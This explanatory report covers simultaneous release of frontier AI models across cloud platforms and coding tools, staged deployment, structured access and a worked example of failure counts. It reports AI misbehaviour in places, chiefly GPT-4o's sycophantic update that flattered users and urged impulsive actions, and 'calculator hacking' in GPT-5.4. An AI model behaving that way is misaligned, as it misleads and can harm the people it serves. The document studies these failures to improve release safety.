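# Releasing a frontier AI model on many cloud platforms and developer tools at once, and what this means for safety

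## How does a frontier model reach many platforms on the same day?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies develop such models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Developers sell access through their own apps and through third-party platforms, which are cloud services and software tools that other companies run. In a simultaneous release, a new model becomes available in all these places on the same day or within a few days.

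In staged deployment, the developer expands access in steps, adding users, capabilities or platforms, and decides before each step whether to continue. This can conflict with releasing on many platforms at once, but a developer can do both by putting a model on every large cloud and letting only a few approved organisations use it. Where the two practices do conflict, much depends on which company handles users' requests.

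### One request, three routes

Suppose a programmer wants Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, to find a bug in her code. The most direct route is through Anthropic itself. She can type her question into the Claude app, or her software can send it through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Anthropic then runs the model, a step called inference. Because Anthropic also holds her account, it knows who she is, or at least who pays, and it can suspend her or withdraw the model without asking anyone.

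Her request also goes through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many of the biology and cybersecurity questions that these safeguards flag go to a less capable Claude model instead. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Newsroom* that it was proposing an industry-wide framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

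Her employer may prefer a cloud model service. If the firm already rents its computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), her software might call Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. AWS then runs the model and sets the quotas. It recommends Bedrock to customers who need AWS to be the sole data processor, the company that handles prompts and outputs on the customer's behalf. AWS also tells Bedrock customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic or any third party. Some models come with extra conditions. When Fable 5.1 launched, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic had designated it a Covered Model, which brings additional retention, review and access policies on every platform.

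AWS runs the service, so it can cut the programmer off. To do the same, Anthropic would presumably have to go through AWS, under whatever terms the two companies have agreed. The clearest public evidence about who controls access comes from Google's equivalent service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google sets each Claude model's retirement date there, and that date can differ from Anthropic's own.

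A cloud provider that offers a model can know its direct customers better than it knows those customers' users. The online shop company Shopify, for example, built Sidekick, an assistant for merchants, on Claude through Google's cloud. On the Google Cloud page for Claude, a Shopify director speaks of "millions of merchants". Google knows Shopify, but only Shopify is well placed to know the merchants.

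The programmer's last option is a coding tool. GitHub Copilot, which belongs to Microsoft, lets her pick a model from a menu in her usual editor. GitHub holds the account and sets the terms of use. GitHub did not say in its launch notice for Fable 5.2 whose machines run the model, but it did tell customers that Anthropic retains prompts and outputs to operate its safety classifiers (GitHub, 2026). So Anthropic receives the text of the conversation even though the programmer's account is with GitHub. Some enterprises qualify for zero data retention, which means nobody stores prompts and outputs after serving the request, and GitHub sends their requests to separate endpoints.

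Several parties can cut off access to Fable 5.2 through Copilot. The administrator of a company's Copilot plan has to turn the model on before any employee can use it, and can turn it off again. GitHub can remove it from Copilot's list of models, and whoever operates the model can stop serving it.

A tool's name doesn't reliably show which company does the computing. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, but a customer can set it up to send every request through Amazon Bedrock, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock*. Customers in Google's preview of OpenAI models can also connect Codex on their own computers to Google's platform, where Google Cloud processes the requests, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026).

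### Who operates the model on a cloud?

Cloud providers offer models under two arrangements, which are hard to tell apart by product name. Either the cloud provider runs the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock, or the developer runs it and the cloud provider handles sign-in and billing.

AWS sells Claude through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. For Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles authentication, access control and billing, while Anthropic manages the infrastructure that runs the models and sets the quotas. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends this version to customers who want every native feature from the first day, and Bedrock to those who must keep their data within AWS. Customers can reach either from the same AWS account, but the legal position differs a good deal. AWS treats Claude Platform on AWS as a third-party offering, excludes it from its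 standard compliance certifications, and makes customers responsible for their own checks.

Google has offered the same two options in full since 23 October 2026, when Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* that an Anthropic-managed option was generally available alongside the existing Google-managed one. Inference runs on Google Cloud even under the Anthropic-managed option, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, so a developer can operate a model on machines that a cloud provider owns.

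Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud model service, is harder to classify because its arrangements changed during 2026. In April, a customer asked on Microsoft's support site what Anthropic kept when people used Claude through Foundry (Meyer, 2026, *Clarification Need*). A moderator replied that Anthropic processed prompts and outputs on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handled identity, billing and API management. Anthropic then added a version that runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, starting with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates the inference for this version and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

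Anthropic lost some customers because of this distinction. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that content flagged by automatic safeguards could still leave Azure for review by Anthropic. It quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry. Anthropic has since changed the terms. As of late November 2026, it stores retained content from the Azure-hosted version on Azure, including flagged content, and keeps only operational data such as classifier scores and billing records elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

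Foundry now has two hosting options for Claude, and Anthropic operates both. AWS offers a version of Claude on Bedrock that it runs itself, but Microsoft has no equivalent on Foundry. Foundry also follows Anthropic's schedule for retiring models, while Google sets its own retirement dates for the models it manages.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who operates the model | Where it runs | Offers Fable 5.2? |
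|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google Cloud | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure | No |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Yes |

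The arrangement also affects how hard a same-day launch is. Where the developer operates the model, the third-party platform mainly provides access to it, so a new model can appear there as soon as the developer's own service has it. Anthropic advertises access to all its models at launch as a benefit of the Anthropic-managed option on Google Cloud. Where the cloud provider operates the model, it needs a working copy and tested software before launch day, so the companies must have co-ordinated in advance. When a model has not yet reached Azure, Anthropic directs Foundry customers to the version on its own infrastructure. In late November, that was still the only way to get Fable 5.2 on Foundry.

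### How exclusive clouds gave way to many sellers

On 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 launched, Microsoft made it available in public preview on its Foundry cloud platform, in paid plans for the coding tool GitHub Copilot, and in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants. Microsoft then held exclusive cloud rights to the models of Anthropic's main rival. New Claude models now routinely appear on AWS too. Amazon's running article on them listed sixteen Claude models on Bedrock by 7 October 2026, after two updates in under two weeks.

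OpenAI's models took longer to spread because a contract gave Microsoft's Azure exclusive distribution rights. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership with an investment of up to $50 billion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*, Microsoft executives worried that the planned AWS product would breach the exclusivity deal, and the company considered legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI ended the exclusivity in April. One day later, AWS unveiled OpenAI models, Codex and a jointly built agent service on Bedrock, so the preparation must have come well before the agreement was signed.

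All three AWS products began as limited previews. A preview is open to selected customers or comes with warnings that the service may change. Once a model is generally available, any eligible customer may use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available on Bedrock about a month after the deal, at the same prices OpenAI charged directly.

Google followed on 21 October 2026, when it and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models would come to Google Cloud. OpenAI said the aim was to give teams access "within the environment where they already work", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Its Frontier AI Models to Google Cloud* (2026). The models run on Google Cloud's infrastructure, according to StartupCafe's Romanian report on Google's announcement, *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026). Google also claims to be the only large cloud provider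 that offers GPT, Gemini and Claude together.

The two OpenAI deals removed the contractual reason for keeping a model on one cloud. Neither was a fully simultaneous release, since both began with previews for limited groups.

Customers and developers both have strong commercial reasons to use the clouds. A large company that already buys from AWS or Google can add a model to its existing invoice, count the cost towards spending it has already committed to, and avoid having to approve a new supplier. An engineering manager quoted by InfoQ said his firm's customer contracts name the permitted data processors, and that staying within that list is how "not to get fired and sued". The clouds also bring the developer revenue it would struggle to find alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that they accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in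 the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, based on the company's filing for its stock market listing.

Selling through cloud providers is expensive for the developer, because the provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. AWS charges the same for Claude Platform on AWS as Anthropic charges directly, so the fee there seems to come out of Anthropic's share. A developer that pays such fees on nearly half its sales has a good reason to give its largest sellers a new model without delay. This is an inference from the figures, and no company has given it as the reason for a launch date.

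### Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026

The launch of Claude Fable 5.2 shows how far the practice has come. Anthropic announced it on a Monday, and on that day customers could find it in:

- the Claude apps and Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform;
- AWS, through both Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS;
- Google Cloud;
- Microsoft Foundry;
- GitHub Copilot.

Online Tech Tips' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) takes its list of the apps, the API and the three clouds from Anthropic's announcement. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) adds the detail about the two AWS products, citing confirmation from AWS. GitHub listed ten places where programmers could use the model through Copilot alone, including Visual Studio Code, GitHub's command-line tool, website and mobile apps, and the JetBrains, Xcode and Eclipse editors.

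The model was announced everywhere on the same day, but some users had to wait for access. GitHub called the model generally available but warned in the same notice that the rollout would be gradual. Users on its Business and Enterprise plans had no access until an administrator switched the model on. In the Claude apps, Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. Actual use must have built up over days or weeks as the rollout continued and administrators decided whether to enable the model. As far as the launch notices show, nobody designed that delay as a safety measure, and it gives no company a point at which it must decide whether to continue.

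### Many platforms, few users

Anthropic released a second model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on the same day. It has the same core capabilities as Fable 5.2 but looser guardrails on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Only trusted researchers can use it, through two limited-access programmes, one for security teams and one for life sciences researchers.

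The two releases are similar in platform coverage but differ in access. Mythos 5.2 is on Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, but an organisation needs to pass verification as well as have an AWS or Azure account before it can use the model. Anthropic also tells Foundry customers to access Mythos models with sign-in tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, although an ordinary API key works for other Claude models. These tokens usually expire after about an hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one compared with a stolen key.

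The pattern dates from at least June 2026, when AWS (2026) announced Fable 5 for all its customers. It offered Mythos 5, the same model without the safety classifiers, only to a small group who already had access to an earlier preview.

Limited access does not always mean that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all entered Google Cloud through a private preview for selected business customers, even though Luna is a fast, cheap model for everyday work. Help Net Security described the preview as a chance for companies to test the models on their own tasks and see whether the results justify the cost.

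## What is staged deployment meant to achieve?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer intends a limited preview as a sales trial or a safety measure, because in both cases a few customers get the model some weeks before everyone else. The delay makes people safer only if somebody uses it to learn about the model, fix problems or make decisions about the release.

Developers and researchers give four main reasons for widening access in steps: to learn from real use before most people have the model, to limit the harm from undiscovered faults, to give defenders time to prepare, and to keep the option of stopping the rollout.

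### Four reasons to go slowly

Testers cannot think of everything that users will try. A developer that starts with a small share of its users can see what goes wrong and fix it before releasing the model to everyone else. This only works if a fault appears during that first stage and somebody notices it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured one kind of misbehaviour in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A first stage of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no case of it.

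A small release also limits the damage from a fault that nobody knows about. A model with a hundred users can give bad advice to at most a hundred people, even if the developer isn't watching. (The limit is weaker for misuse, since one of those users could still do great harm to others.) But if access widens before anyone finds the fault, the developer has only postponed the damage.

Defenders' need for time is most obvious in cybersecurity, where the same model can help a software firm find flaws to fix and a criminal find flaws to exploit. The criminal only has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while the firm has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for customers to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game played in week-long rounds, in which the developer chooses how long defenders have a new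 model before attackers get it. Each step a side attempts has a weekly chance of success that depends on which model that side has, and a shipped patch takes about nine weeks to reach everyone.

In this game, defenders gain little when both sides get the same model. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defenders' losses hardly change. Withholding a new model from everyone also gives defenders no advantage. When defenders get Mythos Preview first, attacks are about a fifth less frequent, and the best head start is 24 weeks.

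The number of weeks deserves little weight. Landolt and colleagues got their success rates by having GPT-5.1 play the role of five security experts, and they chose a penalty for delay from the range in which an intermediate head start is best. The best head start falls to 12 weeks when the game has one software flaw instead of two. The finding that defenders gain from going first is more reliable, because giving them some head start was still best in at least 80% of simulations when the success rates were varied.

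Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026. In Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American organisations, most of them technology firms, to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. So the firms seem to have found many more flaws without giving attackers more to exploit, which is a gain, though a smaller one than a fall in attacks would have been. Mosk also could not see whether customers installed the patches, which protect them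 only once installed.

The option to stop is useful only if someone with the authority to stop makes a real decision before each stage about whether to continue. It helps to set the conditions for continuing in advance. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* describes how Recidiviz, a non-profit that builds software for the criminal justice system, does this. Recidiviz grades its AI tools' outputs as good, partial or bad. Before a tool moves to the next stage, the shares of partial and bad outputs must each meet a threshold, which gets stricter at every stage. Recidiviz also has criteria for moving a tool back a stage, even after full release. A frontier developer that has already announced the date of its next stage has given up much of the option to stop, even if its policy allows it to stop.

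### What a developer can stage

The most familiar method is to stage by users, starting with the developer's own staff, a list of approved organisations or a random sample of accounts. The developer then learns how those people use the model, but very little about anyone else. A random sample is better for finding ordinary faults, but starting with approved security teams is better for giving defenders a head start, so a single first stage may not do both well.

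A developer can also hold back capabilities. It might release a weaker version first, or release the full model without some functions, such as fine-tuning (training the model further on a customer's own data). The developer can then learn whether the available functions cause problems, but not what people will do with the missing ones or what will happen when they combine them with the rest.

Limits on volume, such as a daily quota of requests, keep traffic within what reviewers and monitoring systems can handle. They hinder misuse that depends on quantity, such as spam, but do little about misuse that needs only a few good answers. They can also hide faults that appear only in heavy use or long tasks. A quota on each account is less effective if one person can open accounts on several platforms.

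Staging by platform means starting on one platform, usually the developer's own app, and adding the clouds and coding tools later. The developer then has the records in one place and can correct the model without asking another company. But people use different platforms for different things. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, excluding business accounts, requests through the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Their figures therefore cover little of the work companies do through a cloud. Similarly, a developer that saw few problems in its chat app for a month would still know little about what might go wrong when companies use the model through a cloud.

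A developer that releases a model on many platforms at once can't stage the release by platform, but it can still limit users, capabilities and volume as long as every platform applies the same limits.

### From GPT-2 to controlled access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse, so it published the smallest of four versions in February and the larger ones in May, August and November. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest had 1.5 billion.

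*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI also worked with four outside research groups, including one at Cornell University that showed people hand-picked fake news stories written by GPT-2. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version with roughly 95% accuracy. OpenAI used the evidence from these stages in deciding to continue the release.

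OpenAI could not have used the same evidence to withdraw a version, because it had already published each version's weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone with a suitable computer can run, copy and alter. It also didn't fully control the timetable, because students elsewhere replicated GPT-2 and one group published a similar model. By the time of the last release, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

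Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed getting around this problem by letting people use a model without giving them its file, which they could copy. Users send requests to a model running on computers they do not control. The developer can then vet users, offer different access to different groups, limit their requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The developer also has to stop users from getting around these rules by modifying the model or building a copy.

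Shevlane calls GPT-2's release "selective disclosure" rather than structured access, meaning that OpenAI chose which information to publish and when. Disclosure rarely separates good uses from bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could not generate any text with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

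Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put the choices on a scale with six levels:

- fully closed;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, such as a website where people type requests;
- access through a cloud or an API;
- downloadable weights;
- fully open, with the training data and other components as well.

Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it is both a place on it and a way of moving along it. Stability AI, for example, first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman says serious research into a system's effects on society generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years, so a leak like this can end a stage before anyone has learned much.

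Most frontier models now stay behind controlled interfaces, so access can be widened and later narrowed, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. But nobody can revoke the release of a model with published weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Even with an interface, only the company that runs it can narrow access, and on Amazon Bedrock that company is AWS.

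Shevlane also suggested a central hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who should get access to which capabilities. This partly answered the worry that structured access gives developers too much power. Cloud model services now do the hosting, but they earn money from each customer they admit, so they are hardly the neutral body Shevlane had in mind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the access tiers.

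### Does a careful developer need stages?

The term "staged release" lost its precise meaning once developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, takes it to mean releasing a model narrowly at first and using that period to notice and fix problems. In his blog post *Staged release*, he is sceptical that this matters much.

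Stein-Perlman argues that most new models are only slightly more capable than the last, so there is no great jump to smooth out. A developer could also make stages unnecessary by testing thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something, making the model hard to jailbreak, and monitoring both requests and fine-tuning data for misuse. He thought that no company was doing all of this very well. He concludes that the worse a company is at assessing risk and preventing misuse, the more it needs stages.

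But a company that monitors badly will also learn little from a stage, because it won't see what its early users are doing. Stages would still limit how many people are exposed and could give defenders time, but they can't replace monitoring. Stein-Perlman seems aware of this. He would let companies give fuller access at first to trusted users, or to untrusted users few enough to monitor closely, but adds that the company must "actually monitor them closely".

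He also tentatively asked that companies first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. One person objected that users normally build the scaffolding themselves and would be hard to stop. Another thought that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service could prevent some forms of it, at least briefly while the company checked for problems. Releasing a model in other companies' coding tools on the first day makes this harder, because those tools already provide scaffolding.

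According to the replies, the argument also depends on how much more capable the new model is and whether the company publishes its weights. One commenter agreed that stages are unnecessary if a model does little more than earlier ones, provided it also has no unfixed weaknesses that broader testing would find. The weights matter because staged release at least means not publishing them immediately.

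Stein-Perlman said that small gains were the rule "for now", but there has since been at least one large exception. On ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, according to figures that Mosk cites from a US government evaluation centre and OpenAI. Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Most releases still bring smaller gains, and for those the commenter's condition matters more. A small update can bring a new fault, such as "calculator hacking", the misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues counted in GPT-5.4, which first appeared in GPT-5.1.

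Testing before release has also improved. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, this method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time on the same categories. But the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 21 times higher. It also replays what people asked an older model, so it cannot show what attackers will invent for the new one. Even a developer with unusually good tests can therefore still learn from a first stage.

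### Who gets in first, and who waits?

It is doubtful that a first stage can teach a developer much about attackers. If the developer admits only organisations it trusts, it will see few serious attempts at misuse, so a lack of incidents will prove little. Solaiman and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-2. They could follow amateurs on public forums, but the skilled, well-funded groups most likely to misuse the model were the hardest to observe. They expected staged release to affect mainly attackers of low or moderate skill.

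A developer would learn more about misuse by admitting a few unvetted users under close monitoring, or by paying experts to attack the model, but it still wouldn't know what a patient attacker will do after general release. Vetting early users is much easier to justify when the purpose is to give defenders a head start, because the developer then wants users who are unlike attackers.

The head start puts those outside the programme at a disadvantage. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that developers give defenders better access to AI cyber tools than attackers get, and warns that refusing defenders access altogether can leave them exposed to attackers who obtain similar tools elsewhere. For the riskiest models, it proposes admitting only a few defenders, chosen for how securely they can handle the model and how much other people depend on them. Under such a rule, small firms, schools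 and hospitals would tend to get access late or rely on their suppliers.

Under Project Glasswing, independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws to software firms, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. This may have helped the other firms, but the researchers searching their code had weaker tools than the participants, who had the strongest model available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that a restriction can slow excluded defenders as well as attackers, and that its benefit disappears as attackers find substitutes. A long stage is therefore hard to justify on these grounds once comparable models are easy to get.

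*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, raises a broader objection. While the public waits, the company keeps using the model internally, including to build its successor, so the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can see widens. Outsiders then have less chance to understand and respond to the technology, and power becomes more concentrated. The post estimates that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release, and it recommends against delay unless the company also slows its development and internal use. It acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that public release can help rivals speed up their own AI research.

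This objection is strong against limiting a model to a few partners for months while building the next one, but much weaker against a stage of a week or two that includes ordinary users from the start.

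## How much harm can staging prevent?

Staging makes users wait, so it matters how much harm the wait prevents. A rough calculation suggests that staging prevents little of the harm that occurs before anyone notices a fault, and that most of its benefit comes afterwards, while the companies are still correcting the model.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a new model handles 10 million sessions a day once everyone can use it, and one session in 100,000 results in a harmful failure, which makes 100 harmful failures a day. Someone notices and reports only one failure in ten. After the first report, the developer and its partners need two days to deploy a fix on every platform, a delay called the reaction time.

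If the developer releases the model everywhere at once, someone first recognises a failure after two or three hours, when about ten have occurred. The model keeps failing 100 times a day during the two days the companies spend correcting it, which brings the total to about 210 failures.

Now suppose the developer gives the model 1% of that traffic for three days, then 10% for four days, then all of it, and holds the rollout as soon as anyone recognises a failure. About ten failures still occur up to the first recognised one, because each failure still has a one-in-ten chance of being recognised, but they take longer to happen, a little over three days on average. The first recognised failure will most likely come during the 10% stage, when the model is failing ten times a day, so the two days of reaction time add 20 failures instead of 200. The total is about 30, or an average of 28 after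 allowing for the chance that recognition comes in an earlier or later stage.

Staging therefore saves failures that would have occurred during the reaction time. Their number is the daily failure rate at the moment of recognition multiplied by the days it takes to correct the model. The saving changes a good deal if one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| What changes | Failures if released everywhere at once | Average failures if released in stages |
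|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 210 | 28 |
| The correction takes 2 hours instead of 2 days | 18 | 11 |
| One platform, with 20% of traffic, takes 5 more days to apply the correction | 310 | 37 |
| The companies act only after five recognised failures | 250 | 173 |
| People recognise 1 failure in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 | 1,200 | 1,192 |
| 1 session in 1,000 fails instead of 1 in 100,000 | 20,010 | 210 |

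If a developer can correct a model everywhere within two hours, staging prevents only about seven failures, compared with about 180 in the original example. Fast correction and slow release can partly substitute for each other, so a developer that does one badly needs the other more.

This matters most when several companies serve the same model. A platform with a fifth of the traffic has 20 failures a day, so if it takes five more days to act, a simultaneous release has 100 more failures. That platform then accounts for 140 of the 300 failures that follow recognition. In a staged release, the same slow platform adds only about nine, because it had so little traffic when the fault was recognized. A developer that doubts how quickly its partners can act has a good reason to stage the release.

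### When a stage finds nothing

The first stage in the example would probably miss the fault. At 1% of traffic for three days, the model fails about three times, and the expected number of recognised failures is 0.3. The chance of at least one recognised failure is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, so roughly three times out of four the stage ends without a report. For a 95% chance of a report, the developer would have to stay at 1% for a month, or at 10% for three days. A brief 1% stage is much better at catching common faults, like the one in the last row of the table, which would show up within hours.

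Software companies have worked on this problem for years. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method used at Uber. In its example, a new app feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users over five days. During the early stages, a control group of equal size keeps the old version, and software continuously compares the two groups on measures such as crashes and successful logins.

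Uber's engineers can expand a rollout based on the calendar, as in the worked example, based on a running estimate of the risk, or based on statistical power, which is the chance that the test would detect a problem if there were one. To use statistical power, they decide in advance how large a deterioration they want to catch, such as 2%, and release the feature fully only when enough people have used it for the test to be likely to detect a change of that size. A developer using this rule would not treat three days without problems at 1% as evidence that a rare fault was absent.

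A developer can also watch its first users more closely than it could watch everyone. If reviewers recognised half the failures in the first stage instead of a tenth, the chance of a report would rise from 26% to 78%. Staging would then also reduce the number of failures before recognition, which it doesn't do in the basic example. This seems to be the best argument for a very small first stage, but it depends on the developer having the reviewers and the right to read users' sessions.

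Some failures are too rare to show up in a small trial, so even perfect reviewers would miss them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tried to predict these failures from a small test. For each dangerous question, it estimated the often tiny but nonzero probability that the model would give a harmful answer. In a large release, much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability rises predictably as the number of questions grows.

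Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate, for example, the risk of the worst question in 100,000 from a test of only 1,000. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Although that margin is wide, a developer can learn more from such a forecast than from a trial in which nothing happened.

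The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask after release. In the misuse experiments, another model wrote the questions and did not adapt to the answers it got, but real attackers adapt and can wait for the wider release. Suppose only attackers trigger the fault in the worked example, and the developer admits only vetted users to the first two stages. Both stages would pass without a failure, and all 210 failures would then occur after the release to everyone.

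### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows that a trial can also fail because the developer measures the wrong thing. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

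OpenAI had mixed evidence before the launch. The model generally did well on offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

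The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The full correction took roughly two days after OpenAI recognized the problem, on a product that it ran itself. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

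Unlike the first stage in the worked example, the A/B test probably contained plenty of failures, but OpenAI had no good way to recognise them. It measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and because people often rate flattery highly, a sycophantic answer could count as a success. A trial ten times larger with the same measures might well have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. A longer trial could have helped, since OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

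The rollout was also too quick for staging to limit the damage. Everyone had the update by Friday, two days before OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. If OpenAI had held it at 10% of users until Sunday, tens of millions of people could still have tried it, and their complaints might have been enough to reveal the problem. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not say how much of the evidence a smaller group would have provided.

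Most of the changes OpenAI promised would make it better at recognising faults. It said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. In some cases, it planned to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model and comment on it directly. Volunteers aren't a random sample of users, but they can describe a problem that nobody thought to measure.

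### CrowdStrike in July 2024

The fault in an update from CrowdStrike, a security company, was obvious once computers received it, but the company did not release that kind of update in stages. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration update that changed what the software looked for, and Windows machines that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to businesses that run critical services.

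Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. At first, people had to fix them by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs a few days later. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. The reaction time for customers was therefore much longer than 78 minutes.

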